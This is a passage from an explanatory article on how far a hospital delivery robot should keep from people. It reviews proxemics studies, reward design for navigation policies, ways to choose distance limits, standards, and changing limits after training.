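With its arms stretched fully forward, the robot stopped 31 to 36 centimetres further away than with its arms down. The boundary that would satisfy 80 per cent of people ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres depending on the position of its arms, so the acceptable distance varies even for one robot. Gao and colleagues calculated that a robot with its arms out would have more than a 20 per cent chance of being stopped if it came within 1.10 metres of somebody. It could come that close without exceeding 20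 per cent if it first halted further away and changed its arm position. Our delivery robot might similarly pull in a tray before it passes a patient.

The width of the room affected people's comfort but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot. This suggests that people don't want a robot to come closer just because the corridor is narrow. The recorded distances may be slightly too small, because the robot took a moment to halt after each click.

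People who are walking may accept less distance than people who are sitting still. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers each walked towards a wheeled robot five times in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. Comfort rose sharply with distance at around half a metre and then levelled off. The average rating was 4.04 when the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second and 3.56 when it moved at 2.8.

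A different group of 16 people tested each speed, so some of the difference may come from who was in which group. Both speeds are faster than our robot's one metre per second. Jafari and colleagues chose them because they expected random variation to hide the effects at lower speeds. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that speed matters than as a guide to how fast a hospital robot should go.

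People also care about when a robot moves aside. In a pilot study for *Look Further*, ten people met a delivery robot in a straight corridor. They liked it to move aside for them, but they found it uncomfortably close when it did so at 6 metres, and some found it confusing when it did so at 10 metres. When the robot kept to one side the whole way, some people worried that it might suddenly change course. Ten people are too few to set a limit, but a norm about moving aside may need both a minimum and a maximum distance.

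### Ratings of trained behaviour

Researchers can also train a policy first and then find out what people think of it. In *RLSLM*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a virtual agent with a reward that included a map of discomfort around each person, based on earlier experiments on how people walk around one another. In the map, discomfort is greater in front of a person than behind, so an agent has to stay about a fifth further away in front to cause the same discomfort.

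Thirty university students and staff wore virtual-reality headsets and stood in for a bystander while the agent walked past. They rated 150 walks, covering three navigation methods in each of 50 scenes. RLSLM averaged 4.21 out of 5, 1.12 points more than the better of two rule-based methods. That is a large difference, and it comes from people's judgements rather than distances alone. However, the agents were virtual, and neither rule-based method was a learned policy. The top score on the rating scale in the paper's appendix means that a path is both socially considerate and highly rational, so the ratings mix politeness with efficiency. They also rank methods without showing how close is too close, so a designer couldn't use them to set a boundary or a budget.

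*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) involved no human participants and leaves a study of people's preferences to future work. Its reward uses the zones of personal space that the anthropologist Edward Hall described for people. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, this reward raised the average closest distance from 16 to 67 centimetres for one type of robot policy. Because the reward was for distance, the increase shows that the training worked, but it is still unknown whether people would be more comfortable.

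In one of their results, which conflicts with Kou and colleagues' map, circular zones worked better than zones that pointed in the direction a person was walking. But the test's main social measures were plain distances, which probably favour circular zones, and people might have judged differently.

Comparing such studies is hard because they define their terms differently. Soualhi and colleagues count a robot as inside somebody's personal zone at 45 centimetres or less, while *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.2 metres. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveyed over 100 systems trained with deep reinforcement learning and found no standard social measures.

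A further problem for hospitals is that the participants were much younger than many patients. Nobody in the experiments by Gao, Jafari, Kou and their colleagues was older than 44, and the average age in the first two was about 25. Many patients also can't step out of the way.

### Whose distance to use

People disagree, so a hospital with good measurements still has to choose a limit. In the invented example, satisfying 95 per cent of people takes

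1.0 + 1.645 × 0.2 = 1.33 metres

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the average that covers 95 per cent of a normal distribution. In the 2.4-metre corridor from the previous section, a nurse and a robot leave 1.4 metres between them, so the robot just fits. With the 35-centimetre margin for sensor and prediction errors, it needs 1.68 metres and doesn't. If the corridor were 20 centimetres narrower, the gap would be 1.2 metres, and a robot with perfect sensors could satisfy at most 84 per cent of people. The 1.33 metres is itself an estimate. If it came from 41 people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1.23 to 1.42.

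| Choice | Limit (invented numbers) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 1.00 m | Half of people find it too close |
| 95 per cent of people | 1.33 m | Too wide for some corridors |
| Most sensitive of 100 people | about 1.50 m | Grows with the survey, to about 1.65 m for 1,000 people |
| Set by place | 1.33 m in the lobby, 1.10 m in a narrow corridor | 31 per cent of people in the corridor find it too close |
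| Ask each person | Whatever they prefer | Interrupts people, and some patients can't answer |

Setting the limit by place is probably the most practical choice, but the limit is smaller in a narrow corridor only because there is less space. Given Gao and colleagues' result for the two rooms, the hospital shouldn't assume that people there are happy with less distance. To compensate, it can make the robot slow down, pull in its tray or wait at the end of the corridor. Asking people works best when they will meet the robot many times. A nurse could ask patients once, on admission, and the hospital could store a wider limit for the area around a bed, so the robot wouldn't have to interrupt anyone.

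Real preferences may vary more than the invented ones, nearly all of which lie between 0.6 and 1.4 metres. In *Come Closer* (2023), people who walked up to a stationary robot receptionist kept distances from 0.23 to 2.08 metres. *SensHRPS* (2025) notes that preferred distance also changes with a robot's size, direction, facial expressiveness and social role, which makes results hard to generalise. Earlier research described in *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) found that timid and nervous people wanted a robot to stay further away, and many people in a hospital are nervous.

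#### Norms without a middle

A hospital can set a distance of 1.2 metres as a compromise between 1 and 1.4, but it can't compromise between passing on the left and passing on the right, because a robot that averaged the two would drive down the middle. The hospital should choose the side that most people in the building already use, and a visitor from a country with the other convention will have to adapt.

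Differences between cultures are harder to handle when they concern distance or deference, because people from many cultures use the same corridor. In *SONAR*, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) point out that an adequate distance depends on the situation, the culture and the person. Their system represents how well words like "low" and "medium" fit a given distance. Two metres might be "medium" to degree 0.7 and "low" to degree 0.5, and the robot can adjust these meanings as it interacts with people. In experiments with a small humanoid robot, people enjoyed conversations more when it used the system. The system also adapted successfully to different societies, but only in simulation. In Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), Sharmita Dey of ETH Zurich still lists learning norms across cultures and contexts among the biggest challenges in designing robots that work with people.

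### Who decides

A fast robot often benefits different people from the ones it crowds. The laboratory and the ward want samples delivered quickly. Patients, visitors and cleaners in the corridor gain little from the speed but have to put up with the robot passing close to them. The hospital pays for the robot and is responsible for both its speed and how closely it passes people.

Malle and colleagues propose taking feedback from the community where the robot works. That is better than leaving the numbers to an engineer, but a hospital community contains these opposing interests, and a simple vote among staff would leave out the patients. Dey wants people to supervise what robots learn, but that leaves open which people. It would be reasonable to let the people in the corridor set the boundary and let the laboratory decide how late a sample may be. The hospital would then have to find a budget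 that satisfies both or, if none exists, buy a second robot.

None of the three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards that Gao and colleagues discuss directly defines a socially acceptable distance for a humanoid robot in a public or service setting. All three deal with physical hazards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, ISO 10218-2 covers industrial robot applications, and ISO/TS 15066 covers industrial robots that work alongside people. Physical safety standards are also out of date. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind the technology.

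A standard should probably not set one social distance for every robot, because moving a robot's arms can change the right distance by a third of a metre. The standard could instead require operators to publish the boundary, the budget, whom they asked and how they asked them. A patients' group could then object if operators had surveyed only staff.

### People get used to robots

A limit that suits people in the first week may not suit them a few months later. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* cites a study in which the distance people found comfortable shrank over the first one or two sessions with a robot. Jafari and colleagues found no significant trend in comfort over their five trials. Average ratings fell from 4.25 to 3.81 for the slower robot and rose from 3.44 to 3.81 for the faster one. The two findings are compatible, because five passes on one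 occasion may be too few for people to get used to a robot.

In a hospital, nurses would have time to get used to the robot, but many patients and visitors would be meeting it for the first time. If the hospital surveyed only staff after six months and reduced the boundary to match their answers, the robot would crowd newcomers. People who dislike the robot may start taking another corridor, so a survey in the robot's corridor would miss them and make the robot seem more popular than it is. The hospital should repeat the survey, count newcomers separately, and include people who no longer use the corridor.

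### Changing a limit after training

If a survey shows that the budget is too generous, the hospital usually can't fix it by entering a smaller one. Our robot trained with a budget d of 0.2, but its policy doesn't take d or λ as an input, so changing d to 0.1 has no effect once the robot is in service.

To meet a lower average budget, the hospital can choose at random before each delivery between the current policy and one that never passes narrowly, if it has one. Using each policy for half the deliveries brings the average down to 0.1. A new boundary is harder to accommodate because it changes the cost itself, so the critics have to learn again. A filter can enforce a wider boundary without retraining, but the robot may then complete fewer deliveries. Designers can also make the limit an input and vary it during training, so the policy learns how to behave under different limits.

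Schaible and colleagues do something similar with *style* instead of a cost limit. Their planner has four settings, each from −1 to 1, for how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how much it defers to groups. It is a diffusion model, which starts with a random path and removes the noise in steps. At each step the network estimates the noise, ε, several times with different information, and the program combines the estimates:

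ε = ε(nothing) + w₀[ε(scene) − ε(nothing)] + Σ wᵢ[ε(scene, styleᵢ) − ε(scene)]

The last bracket isolates how a style setting changes the path, and the weight wᵢ sets the strength of that change. The network learned from example paths that each varied only one setting, but the formula can combine several. The table shows results from 500 simulated scenes. The group column gives the share of time the robot spent between two people walking together.

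| Setting | Average distance to nearest person | Time spent splitting a group | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least distance (−1) | 2.27 m | 20.32% | 0% |
| Neutral | 2.38 m | 17.97% | 4% |
| More distance (+0.5) | 2.75 m | 0.55% | 9% |
| Most distance (+1) | 3.28 m | 0.00% | 5% |
| Most deference to groups (+1) | 2.42 m | 7.54% | 0% |

The settings work, and none of them led to a collision, but the steps between them are uneven. Moving the distance setting from −1 to neutral adds 11 centimetres, and moving it from neutral to +1 adds 90, so a hospital would have to measure the effect of each value in its own corridors. The distance setting also kept the robot out of groups more effectively than the group setting did. When Schaible and colleagues combined the least distance with the most deference, the robot still split groups 17.23 per cent of the time, barely less than at neutral.

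A style setting also makes a kind of behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as Schaible and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't replace a budget. They ran the planner on a wheeled robot, which passed people on the left or the right as instructed, but they didn't ask those people what they thought of it.
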